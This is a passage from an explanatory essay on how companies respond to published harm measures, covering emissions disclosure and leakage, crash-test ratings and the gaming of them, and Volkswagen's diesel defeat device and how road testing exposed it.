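The fall was 10% at plants with publicly traded owners and 6% at the rest. It was 14% at plants owned by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021) gives 11% for the S&P 500 because it calculates the additional effect at those companies differently. Yang and colleagues think shareholder pressure explains the pattern. Toffel and Dowell, however, had found that privately owned plants did better on toxic releases.

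The evidence for the shareholder explanation is weaker than the percentages suggest. The gap between public and other owners was not statistically significant. The S&P 500 gap was significant, but the 14% comes from comparing those companies' reporting plants with their own unreported ones, so it grows if the unreported plants get dirtier. Adding up the study's coefficients suggests that this explains most of the gap. Reporting plants of S&P 500 companies improved by only about one percentage point more than other companies' reporting plants. Their unreported plants got about 10% worse relative to other companies' unreported plants, although that estimate is only weakly significant.

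### Moving emissions below the threshold

Yang and colleagues found the same thing when they looked directly at firms with plants on both sides of the threshold. Emission rates at those firms' unreported plants rose by 25% to 56% relative to the plants of firms that had nothing to report. Muller (2024), in *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel-fired power plants*, rounds the top of the range up to 60%. The 25% estimate comes from the more careful analysis, which compares each firm with its own past, but the estimate is only weakly significant.

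This is leakage. Suppose, for example, that a firm owns two plants that can each burn coal, which emits 1 ton of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, or gas, which emits 0.5. The firm has enough gas for 24,000 megawatt-hours a year. At first it uses 8,000 at plant A, which has to report its emissions, and 16,000 at plant B, which is too small to have to report. Then it swaps the two amounts and uses coal for the rest of each plant's output.

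| Invented example | Electricity (MWh) | CO₂ before (tons) | CO₂ after (tons) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A (reports) | 40,000 | 36,000 | 32,000 | −11% |
| Plant B (does not report) | 20,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 | +33% |
| Whole firm | 60,000 | 48,000 | 48,000 | 0% |

Anyone who looks the firm up in the database will see an 11% improvement, but the firm burns the same fuel and emits the same 48,000 tons as before. Plant B is still well below the threshold.

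Yang and colleagues found no evidence that emission rates fell across a firm's plants as a whole, and concluded in 2021 that leakage limited the programme's overall effect. When Yang, Muller and Liang later published the study in the *Journal of Accounting, Auditing & Finance*, they wrote that the reduction "no longer holds at the firm level".

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. About 93% of the firm-level observations are of firms with at least one reporting plant, which leaves only around 50 observations of firms with none. The estimate that compares firms with their own past has a 95% interval from a fall of about 7% to a rise of about 21%. That range only just includes a firm-wide fall as large as the one at reporting plants, so the estimate does not rule out such a fall.

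Plant size also limits how much pollution a firm can shift to its unreported plants, because a plant has to start reporting at 25,000 tons a year. A plant with the sample's average output and average emission rate emits about 1.2 million tons a year, so a 7% cut there is about 85,000 tons, more than three unreported plants could emit in total. The average firm in the study owned about four reporting plants and between one and two unreported ones. Swaps like the one in the example could cancel the gains at a small firm, but are unlikely to at a large utility.

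Leakage, which could have worsened the plants used for comparison, also doesn't account for the original 7% fall. When the researchers removed reporting firms' unreported plants from the comparison, the estimated fall was still between 5.5% and 7.7%.

The leakage result is more convincing as evidence of motive, because rearranging production costs money and a firm would do it only if it expected to benefit from a better public figure. Muller advises governments to make the reporting requirement as broad as possible, which leaves firms fewer places to move emissions to.

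### Company totals in Britain

Another remedy is to make each company publish a single total. Britain did this in 2013, when it required companies incorporated in the UK and listed on major stock exchanges to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. As in the American case, much of the information was already public. Power stations, steel mills and other sites in the European Union's carbon market reported their emissions to a public register, but anyone who wanted a company's total had to find out which sites it owned and add up their figures.

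In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021) added up emissions for the years around the change. They compared the British companies' sites, in the UK and elsewhere in Europe, with those of listed companies from other European countries. The British companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to the others. This fall was measured in tons from the carbon market's verified records, so a company couldn't produce it by presenting its emissions favorably in its annual report. Emissions relative to sales fell by about 10%, and profit margins did not change significantly.

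Moving production from one European site to another would not have hidden these companies' emissions, because the researchers counted both sites. But they had no data on sites outside Europe, so they could not rule out that companies moved emissions there. Companies can also outsource their dirtiest work to suppliers. The 2013 rules also introduced other environmental reporting duties, which might explain part of the fall.

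Researchers disagree about how much disclosure pushes emissions elsewhere, an effect called leakage. *Measuring Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, a theoretical paper, finds that mandatory disclosure causes leakage even when firms must report their supply chains' emissions. But Tan, Luo and Su compared countries in *Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions* and found that both firms' own emissions and those of their supply chains fell after disclosure became mandatory. Supply-chain figures are often based on estimates, so this finding doesn't settle the disagreement.

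Carbon disclosure has not worked everywhere. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study of US state programmes that found mandatory reporting had no effect on power plants' emissions. They suggest that a national programme with standard, timely figures is harder to ignore.

### The US programme since 2025

On 16 September 2025, EPA proposed to end greenhouse gas reporting for 46 categories of source, including power plants. Only the oil and gas industry would remain in the programme, with its reporting suspended until 2034. The agency's reason was that the programme "imposes significant cost on the regulated community" (SBA Office of Advocacy, *EPA Proposes to Repeal Most Greenhouse Gas Reporting Requirements*, 2025).

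EPA had not made the proposal final by July 2026, but it had already interrupted the data. It did not publish the 2024 figures in autumn 2025, when they were due. In February 2026 it moved the deadline for the 2025 reports from 31 March to 30 October (EPA, *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025*, 2026). The delay affected about 8,200 large emitters, and EPA said it would finish ending the reporting requirement by October (Chemnick, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*, 2026). EPA later added what looked like another postponement to its agenda.

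The Environmental Integrity Project, a campaign group, obtained the missing 2024 figures through a Freedom of Information Act request and posted them online, as it describes in *EIP Releases 2024 Industrial Greenhouse Gas Data After Trump Halts Reporting Program*. Facilities had reported 2.69 billion tons, slightly less than in 2023. The request worked because companies had already submitted their 2024 figures when EPA stopped publishing. A records request can only obtain records the government holds, so a request for the 2025 figures would find nothing until companies filed them.

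Outsiders have also tried to replace a separate EPA publication, the annual inventory of national emissions. *The University of Maryland steps up* (Lyon, 2026) reports that the agency failed to release the inventory two years in a row and that researchers at the university produced their own. A university can estimate the national total, but it can't require individual facilities, such as cement plants, to report their annual emissions.

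Power plants' emissions data are less likely to become unavailable than other facilities', because the older dataset draws on reports the plants make under other federal programmes. As long as those reports continue, a determined analyst can still work out a plant's emission rate, as one could in 2009. But if Yang and colleagues are right, plants responded to how easily people could find and compare the figures, and ending the programme would remove that ease.

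Many of the companies that have to report their emissions did not want federal reporting to end. *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*, a briefing by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, describes businesses asking EPA to keep all or part of the program. Some need the data to satisfy foreign governments or to show customers that their products are relatively low in carbon. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) reports that the oil and gas industry tried to preserve the federal system while weakening its methane rules. So even a metric supported by the firms it covers can be at risk if the government that collects it loses interest.

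The threat that published emissions data will lead to regulation has also weakened. On 14 September 2026 the government repealed most of its 2024 carbon limits for power plants, and it proposed to repeal all the remaining ones. EPA (2026) estimated that the repeal would save up to $310 billion. If power companies had been cutting emissions partly because they expected the data to lead to limits, they now have less reason to.

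Several states are trying to keep the reporting going. New York adopted its own mandatory programme in December 2025, partly to protect against a federal withdrawal, and expects the first reports in June 2027. But at least nine state programmes refer to the federal rules. New Jersey's requirements for gas utilities use EPA's measurement methods without specifying a version, so the requirements could become obsolete if EPA deletes those methods. Colorado specified a version but still relied on EPA's reporting software. By 2026 that software was out of date for most of the facilities that had to report, so the state agreed to accept late reports while it built a replacement.

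## Crash-test ratings for cars

Factories and power stations mostly report their own emissions, and outsiders can seldom check the figures. Crash-test ratings avoid that problem because an outside body crashes cars that are on sale. Engineers can also remove the bumper and see fairly easily what the carmakers changed in response.

The US government has published crash-test results since the late 1970s. Euro NCAP, backed by several European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, has done so since 1997. American insurers pay for a third programme, run by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). None of these programmes can stop a carmaker from selling a car that does badly in its tests.

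### How a crash becomes a star rating

In 1972 Congress told the government to give buyers a measure of how well different cars protect people in a crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ran the first tests in 1978 under its New Car Assessment Program (NCAP). *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the procedure. NHTSA bought the basic version of each model from a dealer. A contractor belted a dummy the size of an average man into each front seat and towed the car into a rigid wall at 35 mph.

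Sensors in the dummies recorded the forces on the head and chest. Researchers had used laboratory experiments and real crashes to work out the chance of a severe injury at a given reading. The relationship is S-shaped. On one curve that NHTSA has used, the chance of a severe head injury is 3% at a head reading of 500, 17% at 1,000, and 56% at 1,500.

NHTSA then combined the chances for the head and the chest. Suppose a driver's readings imply a 5% chance of a severe head injury and a 10% chance of a severe chest injury. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. Until 2010, five stars meant a combined chance of 10% or less and four stars meant 11% to 20%, so the driver's seat in this example would get four stars. Driver's seats with combined chances of 2% and 9% would both get five stars.

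American law already required a frontal crash test at 30 mph. Makers certify their own cars, and a car that fails can bring a recall and heavy penalties. Because the law bans cars that fail, regulators have to set a standard that makers can meet across all the cars they sell. Ratings can use a test that many cars do badly on, since a poor rating doesn't stop a car from being sold. NHTSA ran the legal test 5 mph faster for its ratings. Crash energy rises with the square of the speed, so the faster test involved 36% more energy and revealed differences between cars that had all passed the legal one.

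NHTSA later raised the speed of the legal test to 35 mph, phasing in the change from September 2007. By then most cars were scoring four or five stars at that speed, so the new requirement was much less disruptive than it would have been in 1978.

### Euro NCAP's first results

European makers also had to pass legal crash tests, but nobody published the results. Euro NCAP published its first ratings on 4 February 1997, for seven popular small cars. Its frontal test crashed each car at 40 mph into a crushable barrier that covered 40% of the car's width, on the driver's side. Many real head-on collisions are off-centre like this, and they put more strain on the structure around the driver than hitting a flat wall does.

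The maximum rating was four stars. According to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* (2017), the Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three, four other cars got two, and the top-selling Rover 100 got one. Rover stopped selling the car within about a year. Its design dated from 1980, so the rating probably hastened a decision Rover would have had to make soon anyway.

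Leading carmakers attacked the tests and said it was "impossible" for a car to get four stars. Five months later, the Volvo S40 got four. Nobody can design a car in five months, so the S40 is evidence that the makers were wrong about what was possible, but not that the ratings had changed how they built cars. Later results are stronger evidence of that change. The European Commission describes a steady stream of four-star cars from July 1997, followed by the first five-star car, the Renault Laguna, in 2001. Some makers said five stars was too much to ask of a small car, until the Renault Modus got five in 2004. By then Renault was using its stars in advertisements.

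Euro NCAP also tested how badly each car would injure a pedestrian, but makers did much less to improve those results. None of the first seven cars did well, and years later only one car had received four stars for pedestrian protection and fewer than 7% had received three. The Commission called the industry's response very poor and expected improvement only when a new law came into force. The tester, the cars and the publicity were the same as for occupant protection, but pedestrians don't choose the car that hits them. In 2009 Euro NCAP began counting pedestrian protection towards a single overall rating, so a maker that wanted five stars had to give pedestrians some protection too.

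### The insurers' small-overlap test

By 2012 nearly every new vehicle in America was rated "good", the top rating, in the main frontal test run by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurers' group. Like Euro NCAP's test, it struck 40% of the car's width. But people were still dying in frontal crashes, and IIHS found that about a quarter of those that killed or seriously injured drivers of good-rated vehicles involved only the front corner, as when a car clips a tree or an oncoming car. Such a crash often misses the strong rails along the car's frame that would absorb most of the energy, so the force goes into the structure around the driver's seat.

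IIHS therefore introduced a test in which only 25% of the car's width hits a rigid barrier, at 40 mph. At first, about 10% of the vehicles it tested earned a good rating and 40% earned a poor one. By June 2016, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 makers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good rating.

The design changes that followed the IIHS test are unusually clear evidence that a harm metric changed what companies did. No law required the test, and IIHS was the only organisation in the world running it, so regulation can't explain the changes, whereas smog rules may explain why refineries became cleaner. The changes were also physical, such as stronger door pillars, while a fall in reported pollution may only reflect a change in reporting.

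IIHS had tested only the driver's side, because many cars carry no one but the driver. In 2016 its engineers took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crash-tested them on the passenger side.

| Vehicle | Passenger-side rating | What happened on the passenger side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Slightly weaker structure |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Nearly identical structure, but a dummy's head slid between the airbags |
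| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more crushing of the cabin |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Much more crushing of the cabin |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Much more crushing of the cabin |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more crushing, and the door hinge pillar tore off |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more crushing, and the door opened |

Only one of the seven did as well on the passenger side. The Encore's structure was as strong on both sides, though, and the CR-V's small difference could have been normal variation between tests. The other four were clearly weaker on the passenger side, which IIHS had not been testing. On the RAV4 and the Rogue, engineers could see the difference once they took the bumper covers off. The CX-5 and the Forester looked symmetrical, and IIHS thinks their makers had probably used stronger or slightly thicker material on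 the driver's side only.

Drivers were better protected, and IIHS had encouraged makers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, so it would be unfair to call this gaming. But some makers did only what the test rewarded and left the passenger's side as it was. That omission mattered, because more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014.

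IIHS also ran its older 40% test on the passenger side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both did well. Makers sell many of the same models in countries that drive on the left, where testers run that kind of crash on the opposite side. The RAV4 was therefore equally strong on both sides in the kind of crash that testers ran on both sides, but not in the kind that only IIHS ran, and on one side.

IIHS began rating passenger-side protection in 2017. By 2023 virtually every vehicle it tested rated good on both sides.

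### Whether better ratings mean fewer deaths

IIHS later checked whether its small-overlap ratings predicted deaths on the road. In *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), IIHS matched vehicles in frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020 to their driver-side ratings. It divided the number of drivers who died by the number in police-reported frontal crashes, and adjusted for vehicle type, vehicle weight and driver demographics.

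Compared with drivers of poor-rated vehicles, drivers of marginal-rated vehicles were 5% less likely to die, those in acceptable-rated vehicles 11% less likely, and those in good-rated vehicles 12% less likely. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from improving a vehicle's rating from poor to acceptable.

The federal crash records don't identify small-overlap crashes, so the 12% covers frontal crashes of every kind. If small-overlap crashes still caused 25% of frontal-crash deaths and the whole benefit came from them, the risk of dying in one would have to fall by about 48% (12 divided by 25), which would be a very large effect. Stronger cabins may also help in other frontal crashes, or part of the 12% may have nothing to do with the vehicles.

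Careful drivers may prefer cars with good ratings, which would lower those cars' death rates even if the cars were no safer. *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?* (Liu, Ranjan and Shiller, 2020) separated the effect of the driver from that of the car with a threshold comparison, like the one in the study of OSHA's press releases. Cars just above and just below the cut-off for a better grade should be about equally safe, so if the death rate drops suddenly at the cut-off, the most likely explanation is that the better grade attracted safer drivers.

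Liu and colleagues concluded that this problem affects even studies of collisions between two cars, which are among the best earlier evidence. The European Commission relies on such a study when it reports that cars with three or four stars are about 30% safer than cars with two or none. IIHS adjusted for demographics, but drivers of the same age and sex can drive very differently. Its 12% is therefore best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it comes from an organisation assessing its own test.

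The totals that rating bodies publish are much weaker evidence. For its twentieth anniversary, Euro NCAP announced that its tests had helped save more than 78,000 lives. According to a footnote, this is the estimated number of car occupants' deaths prevented between 1998 and 2015. The ratings may well have saved thousands of people, but the figure can't show this because it doesn't separate the deaths they prevented from those prevented by seat-belt use, speed enforcement, better roads or new laws. Europe's legal crash tests, for example, became stricter in 1998, a year after the first ratings.

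A 2024 study argues that the American frontal test stopped being useful decades ago. It compared 31 tests of small and midsize cars from about 1980 to 2020. The driver's head reading fell by 40% in the first decade and was 76% below the 1980 level by 2020, but the drop after 1990 was not statistically significant. Chest readings barely changed after 1990. The study concluded that carmakers were merely "tuning" seat belts and airbags to get stars.

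It also examined real frontal crashes. Among belted drivers, 1.66% were seriously or fatally injured in cars from before 1990, compared with 1.39% in cars from 2010 or later, a difference well within the margin of error. Only 0.33% of belted occupants' crashes were as violent as the test, and these caused 8.6% of the severe injuries. About half of the severe injuries happened in crashes that changed the car's speed by less than 26 mph. A belt and airbag stiff enough for a very violent crash may be too stiff for an older person in a milder one.

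This worry about designing for a single speed is reasonable, though such tuning is legal, unlike the makers' later cheating on emissions tests. But the road data can't support the claim that nothing improved. The standard errors on the two injury rates are 0.37 and 0.33 percentage points. If the samples are independent, a 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 75% to a rise of about 42%. The study also estimated that the risk of severe injury in crashes about as violent as the test had roughly halved since around 1990. It found that higher risks in milder crashes cancelled this gain, but it assumed the earlier risk for the mildest crashes because it had no measurement.

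Some of its test results also show improvements beyond tuning cars to the test. The wall between the engine and the cabin moved 235 mm towards the occupants in the cars from around 1980, compared with 17 mm in those from around 2020. The improvement after 1990 was statistically significant.

### Whether buyers respond

NHTSA's own publications can't have reached many buyers. It printed 25,000 copies of its brochure for 2004 models, which came out after people had already bought more than 46% of that year's new vehicles. Most people who saw the ratings saw them elsewhere. Magazines such as Consumer Reports used them, and carmakers told GAO the ratings had become an important marketing tool.

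A rating's effect on sales is hard to measure because a safe car may also be well built, comfortable or fashionable. *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* (Duong and Scott, 2025), a paper for the American Economic Association's 2026 meeting, uses the insurers' annual awards to address this problem. IIHS gives its "Top Safety Pick" award to vehicles that do well enough across a set of tests, and it changes the requirements almost every year. A car rated "acceptable" on one test can therefore lose the award without becoming any less safe, if the next year's award requires a higher rating.

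Duong and Scott compared sales in Texas between 2014 and 2019 while holding the individual test results constant, so that only the award varied. Their results fit earlier research, including work on restaurant grades, in which buyers responded strongly to simple signals. Makers advertise the award when they win it, so the measured response includes the effect of the advertising, though this hardly matters to a maker deciding whether to strengthen a car.

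Makers also react to individual results, often within a couple of years. The Nissan Kicks, redesigned for 2025, rated poor in a test that emphasises protection for people in the back seat. IIHS (2026) reported that Nissan changed the rear seat belts in June 2026 and vehicles built since then rate good and qualify for an award. The 2027 Kia Telluride also qualifies, but only if it was built after June 2026, because earlier ones had worse headlights, according to IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026).

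### When nearly every car gets five stars

By 2004, American ratings were clustered near the top of the five-star scale. Drivers' seats averaged 4.6 stars in the frontal test and 4.4 in the side test, and more than 95% of that year's crash tests earned four or five stars. GAO concluded that the ratings gave makers little reason to improve and buyers little help in choosing. It also thought the programme had made cars safer, so the high ratings partly reflected real improvement.

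But cars with high scores could still be dangerous. NHTSA's side test used a barrier about as high as a compact car, and its star rating left out head injuries. By then, many vehicles on American roads were pickups and SUVs, whose fronts can hit a car at window height. IIHS used a taller barrier and counted head injuries. Of the 27 vehicles that IIHS rated poor, mainly because they had no side airbags, 21 had four or five stars from NHTSA.

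Publishing finer scores is one answer. Liu and colleagues estimated each vehicle's risk of killing its driver on a continuous scale, then simulated what people would have bought if they had seen it. In the simulation, deaths fell by 7.4%, or about 1,850 a year in the United States. This estimate depends on a model of how buyers would use a number they have never seen, and it mostly leaves out how makers would react. A cut-off can push a maker whose car falls just short to improve it slightly, but it gives no reason to go further. Liu and colleagues argue that losing this incentive would cancel the benefit only if the effect were large.

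Rating bodies have mostly chosen to make the tests harder. NHTSA did so in 2011, adding injury measures, a smaller dummy and a crash into a pole. By 2020 most vehicles were again getting four or five stars, and fewer than three was rare. IIHS has raised the bar more often, as the dates in IIHS's *News releases* show:

| New or tougher IIHS test | First results | Vehicles rated good |
|---|---|---|
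| Small overlap, driver's side | 2012 | About 10% |
| Side crash with more energy | October 2021 | 1 of 20 small SUVs |
| 40% frontal crash with a dummy in the back | December 2022 | 2 of 15 small SUVs |
| Automatic braking at higher speeds | April 2024 | 1 of 10 small SUVs |
| Neck injuries in rear-end crashes | January 2026 | 4 of 18 small SUVs |

The number of vehicles that earn its awards rises and falls in the same way. In February 2022, 101 vehicles qualified. A year later, under stricter requirements for headlights, side protection and avoiding pedestrians, 48 qualified.

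IIHS can move this quickly because it answers to insurers and can change a test by an internal decision. NHTSA usually asks the public and the industry to comment first. Frequent changes can make used cars harder to compare, though, because a "good" rating from one year may not mean the same as a "good" from another.

### Heavy cars and a broken seat

The frontal test crashes a car into a fixed wall, which is roughly equivalent to a head-on collision with a car of the same weight. The frontal ratings therefore don't account for differences in weight, one of the main factors in who survives a real collision. NHTSA warns people to compare frontal ratings only between vehicles within 250 pounds of each other. If a small car and a large SUV collide, the people in the small car are in much more danger, even if both vehicles have five stars.

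Wall tests may have made this worse. A heavier vehicle has more energy to absorb when it hits the wall, and some experts told GAO that manufacturers had responded by stiffening the fronts of large vehicles. A stiffer front helps protect the people inside but can injure people in a car it hits.

Duong and Scott argue that the ratings should not include weight, even though including it would make them more accurate for buyers. An extra 1,000 pounds can raise the risk of death in the other vehicle by up to 47%. If ratings rewarded weight, people would buy heavier cars, which would endanger other drivers and lead some of them to buy heavier cars too. Duong and Scott estimate that for every 100 pounds added to the average vehicle, buyers would choose one 7 pounds heavier.

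This arms race is fairly weak, because if the 7 pounds set off another half-pound and so on, the total comes to less than 108 pounds. Even so, Duong and Scott put the immediate cost in road deaths at up to $215 million, and people in older, lighter cars would bear most of the harm. So a rating that is more accurate for the person reading it can still leave everyone else worse off.

Ratings can also hide a serious fault among good results. Euro NCAP's overall rating is a composite score, a weighted sum of many separate indicators. In 2025 Euro NCAP gave four stars to the MG3, a cheap small car from the Chinese-owned brand MG. Its *MG 3 receives four stars* (2025) reports that the latch on the driver's seat failed during the frontal crash, which twisted the seat and increased the forces on the dummy's right leg. Euro NCAP had not seen such a failure since it began testing in 1997.

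The car still got four stars, because the rules didn't allow points to be deducted for a broken part and the car scored well enough in the rest of the assessment. MG had recently added driver-assistance systems after Euro NCAP's Australasian counterpart gave the car three stars. Those systems may prevent crashes, but they don't protect a driver whose seat comes loose during one.

Euro NCAP told people to consider other cars, even though this one had four stars. It also reported the fault to the authorities that had approved the car for sale and promised to change its scoring. MG first blamed the testers for not latching the seat properly, then agreed to redesign the latch on new cars, but it did not plan to change the cars customers already owned. A rating gives a maker a reason to improve the next car it sells, but fixing a fault in cars already on the road usually takes a recall.

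### The ratings in 2026

Euro NCAP introduced tougher tests in 2026. In November, mobiFlip's *Euro NCAP 2026* (2026) reported that nine of the ten latest cars earned five stars under the new rules. The exception, the electric Nissan Leaf, got four because it lacked some radar equipment, according to iMagazine's *Testy Euro NCAP* (2026). Ten cars is a small sample, but scores seem to be clustering near the top again within a year of the change.

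A more favourable explanation is that makers may have designed for the new tests in advance, since Euro NCAP plans its changes years ahead. If so, the tests had much of their effect before anyone published a result. By contrast, the insurers' small-overlap test produced poor ratings at first, and makers redesigned their cars afterwards. Whichever explanation is right, the star ratings did little to help someone choosing among those nine cars in November.

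The American programme is moving more slowly. In late 2024 NHTSA decided to add pedestrian protection and several driver-assistance features, starting with 2026 models. It adopted most of Euro NCAP's pedestrian test methods, 27 years after Euro NCAP first used such tests. NHTSA (2025) later postponed the changes to 2027 models. According to Claims Journal (2025), a group representing nearly all the major carmakers had complained that the agency had not published the pedestrian test procedures.

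NHTSA released its first pedestrian results in September 2026. According to its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, 102 models from 10 makers met the standard. The announcement didn't say how many models failed, and a model's page can also show that its results were "not submitted". A pass or fail appears in a separate box and doesn't change a car's stars. Driver-assistance features earn a checkmark on NHTSA's website, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety Ratings Program (NCAP)*. A maker can therefore ignore pedestrian safety and still advertise five stars, as makers could under Euro NCAP before 2009.

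In August 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying its updated crash ratings and overall rating by another two years, according to *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026), PRIA's summary of the notice. The agency also proposed dropping a rollover manoeuvre and a side-airbag test. The testing company TÜV Rheinland reports in *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP)* that the agency believes both have achieved their original safety goals.

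Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that NHTSA wants to give carmakers until 2031, two years longer than planned, to fit automatic emergency braking that meets a new standard. NHTSA's administrator said the technology had not progressed as fast as expected. IIHS already gives its awards only to vehicles that have automatic braking as standard and do well in a test of avoiding pedestrians, and 63 vehicles had qualified by March 2026.

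## Laboratory emissions tests and the diesel scandal

Exhaust tests are easier to cheat than crash tests, because software continually adjusts how hard a car's pollution controls work but can't change how hard the car hits a barrier. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had sold diesel cars in the United States whose software detected the official test and ran the pollution controls properly only during the test.

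The pollutants at issue were nitrogen oxides (NOx), which help form ozone and fine particles and can trigger asthma attacks. Unlike a star rating, the official emissions test determines whether a carmaker can sell the car.

### How makers got a car approved

Volkswagen's plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice describes how American regulators approved cars for sale. For each model year and each group of similar cars, the maker sent EPA the results of the official test and a description of the engine and its pollution controls. If EPA was satisfied, it issued the certificate the maker needed to sell the cars. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) issued its own approvals under standards at least as strict as EPA's.

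The test takes place indoors on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. A driver follows a fixed sequence of speeds and accelerations while instruments measure tailpipe emissions. Every car gets the same sequence, which makes the results comparable. But regulators publish the sequence, so engineers know in advance what the driver will do.

Europe used a similar procedure, the New European Driving Cycle, both to enforce pollution limits and to produce the fuel consumption figures on showroom labels. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) describes how carmakers prepared for it. Outside facilities ran the tests, but carmakers paid them and supplied the cars. Carmakers removed optional equipment, side mirrors and roof racks, taped over body seams and over-inflated the tyres. They could also calibrate an engine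 to do especially well at the test speeds. European rules did not expressly forbid modified cars, while American rules were much more explicit about the car and the procedure.

### What counts as a defeat device

Preparing a car for the test is different from fitting a defeat device, but the two can be hard to tell apart. All modern engines adjust their pollution controls according to conditions such as temperature, speed and gear. American law required makers to tell EPA about each adjustment and justify it. An adjustment was a defeat device if it made the controls less effective in conditions drivers could expect in normal use. The law made exceptions for conditions that the official test substantially covered, for starting the engine, and for protecting the vehicle against damage or accident. Software that eased off the controls could therefore be legal if it did so to protect the engine,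 but not if it did so because nobody was testing the car.

Volkswagen's software plainly crossed that line. In 2006 its engineers were designing a diesel for the American market, where a much stricter NOx limit was about to take effect. According to the plea agreement, supervisors realised that they couldn't design a car that met the limit and would attract enough buyers. Engineers therefore wrote software that recognised the published driving sequences used in emissions tests. When it detected a test, the software ran the car in a mode that met the limit, and otherwise it used one that could emit 35 times as much NOx as the limit allowed. Some engineers objected that autumn, but a supervisor decided to go ahead and told them, in substance, not to get caught.

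Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, did something similar with its larger 3.0-litre engines, which clean their exhaust by injecting a mixture of urea and water. Outside the test, the software injected less of the mixture. This allowed a smaller tank, which left more room in the boot, and let the cars go further between services. Full pollution control was possible in these cars, but it would have made them harder to sell.

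In 2012 parts began to fail in some of the 2.0-litre cars. Engineers suspected that the software was leaving cars in test mode on ordinary roads, which strained exhaust systems that Volkswagen had not designed to run that way for long. They changed the cheating software so that cars would start in road mode and switch to test mode only when they detected a test. To detect tests more reliably, the software would also check whether the steering wheel was turning, since it stays still when a car is tested on rollers. Volkswagen installed the change in customers' cars and told owners and regulators that it was an improvement.

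### Three diesels on California roads

No laboratory test that followed the published sequence could have exposed this software. Someone had to measure the exhaust during ordinary driving. By 2012 researchers could do that with a portable emissions measurement system, a set of instruments that travels in the car and samples its exhaust.

The European Commission's research centre had already used such equipment to show that diesels approved under several generations of European limits emitted on average four to seven times the permitted NOx on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to find out how diesels performed in the United States, where the limits were tighter. The engineers had proposed a budget of about $194,000 with various options, and received about $69,000, according to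 slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) tested three cars, Vehicles A, B and C. They drove the cars on motorways around Los Angeles, in the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and up and down a mountain road. They also took Vehicle B on a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. CARB's laboratory put Vehicles A and B through the official test. The NOx limit was 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

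| Car | NOx control | Official laboratory test | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | NOx trap | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Vehicle B | Urea injection | Less than 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Vehicle C | Urea injection | Not part of this comparison | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road |

Vehicle A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. The laboratory test includes a cold start, when engines usually emit more, while the road tests began with warm engines. That difference should have lowered the road results relative to the laboratory ones.

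Vehicle C met the limit in city traffic, which is evidence against the excuse that the technology didn't work outside a laboratory. But it exceeded the limit about tenfold on the mountain road, so a high reading on a hard route can't prove cheating. Vehicle B's results also depended on the driving. It averaged six times the limit on its long trip but dropped below the limit on flat stretches with the cruise control on.

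Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars. Their measurements showed elevated emissions from two of them, but not the cause. The university confirmed that those two were Volkswagens in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015).

### From the measurement to the admission

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. In April a task force told a senior manager what it might cost the company if regulators found the software, including the possible fine per car. Supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate with regulators.

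CARB, working with EPA, tested cars itself and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen blamed driving patterns and technical faults, and offered software and hardware "fixes". In January 2015 CARB refused to approve the 2016 cars with 3.0-litre engines until Audi confirmed that they didn't have the same problem. In March Audi falsely told CARB that they didn't, and CARB approved the cars the next day.

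The regulators then threatened not to certify Volkswagen's other 2016 diesels. In August, supervisors approved a script for a meeting with CARB that would conceal the defeat device and, they hoped, win approval for the new cars. At the meeting on 19 August, an employee ignored the script and explained that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the test rollers than on the road. A supervisor formally admitted on 3 September that Volkswagen had used a defeat device. EPA issued its public notice of violation on 18 September.

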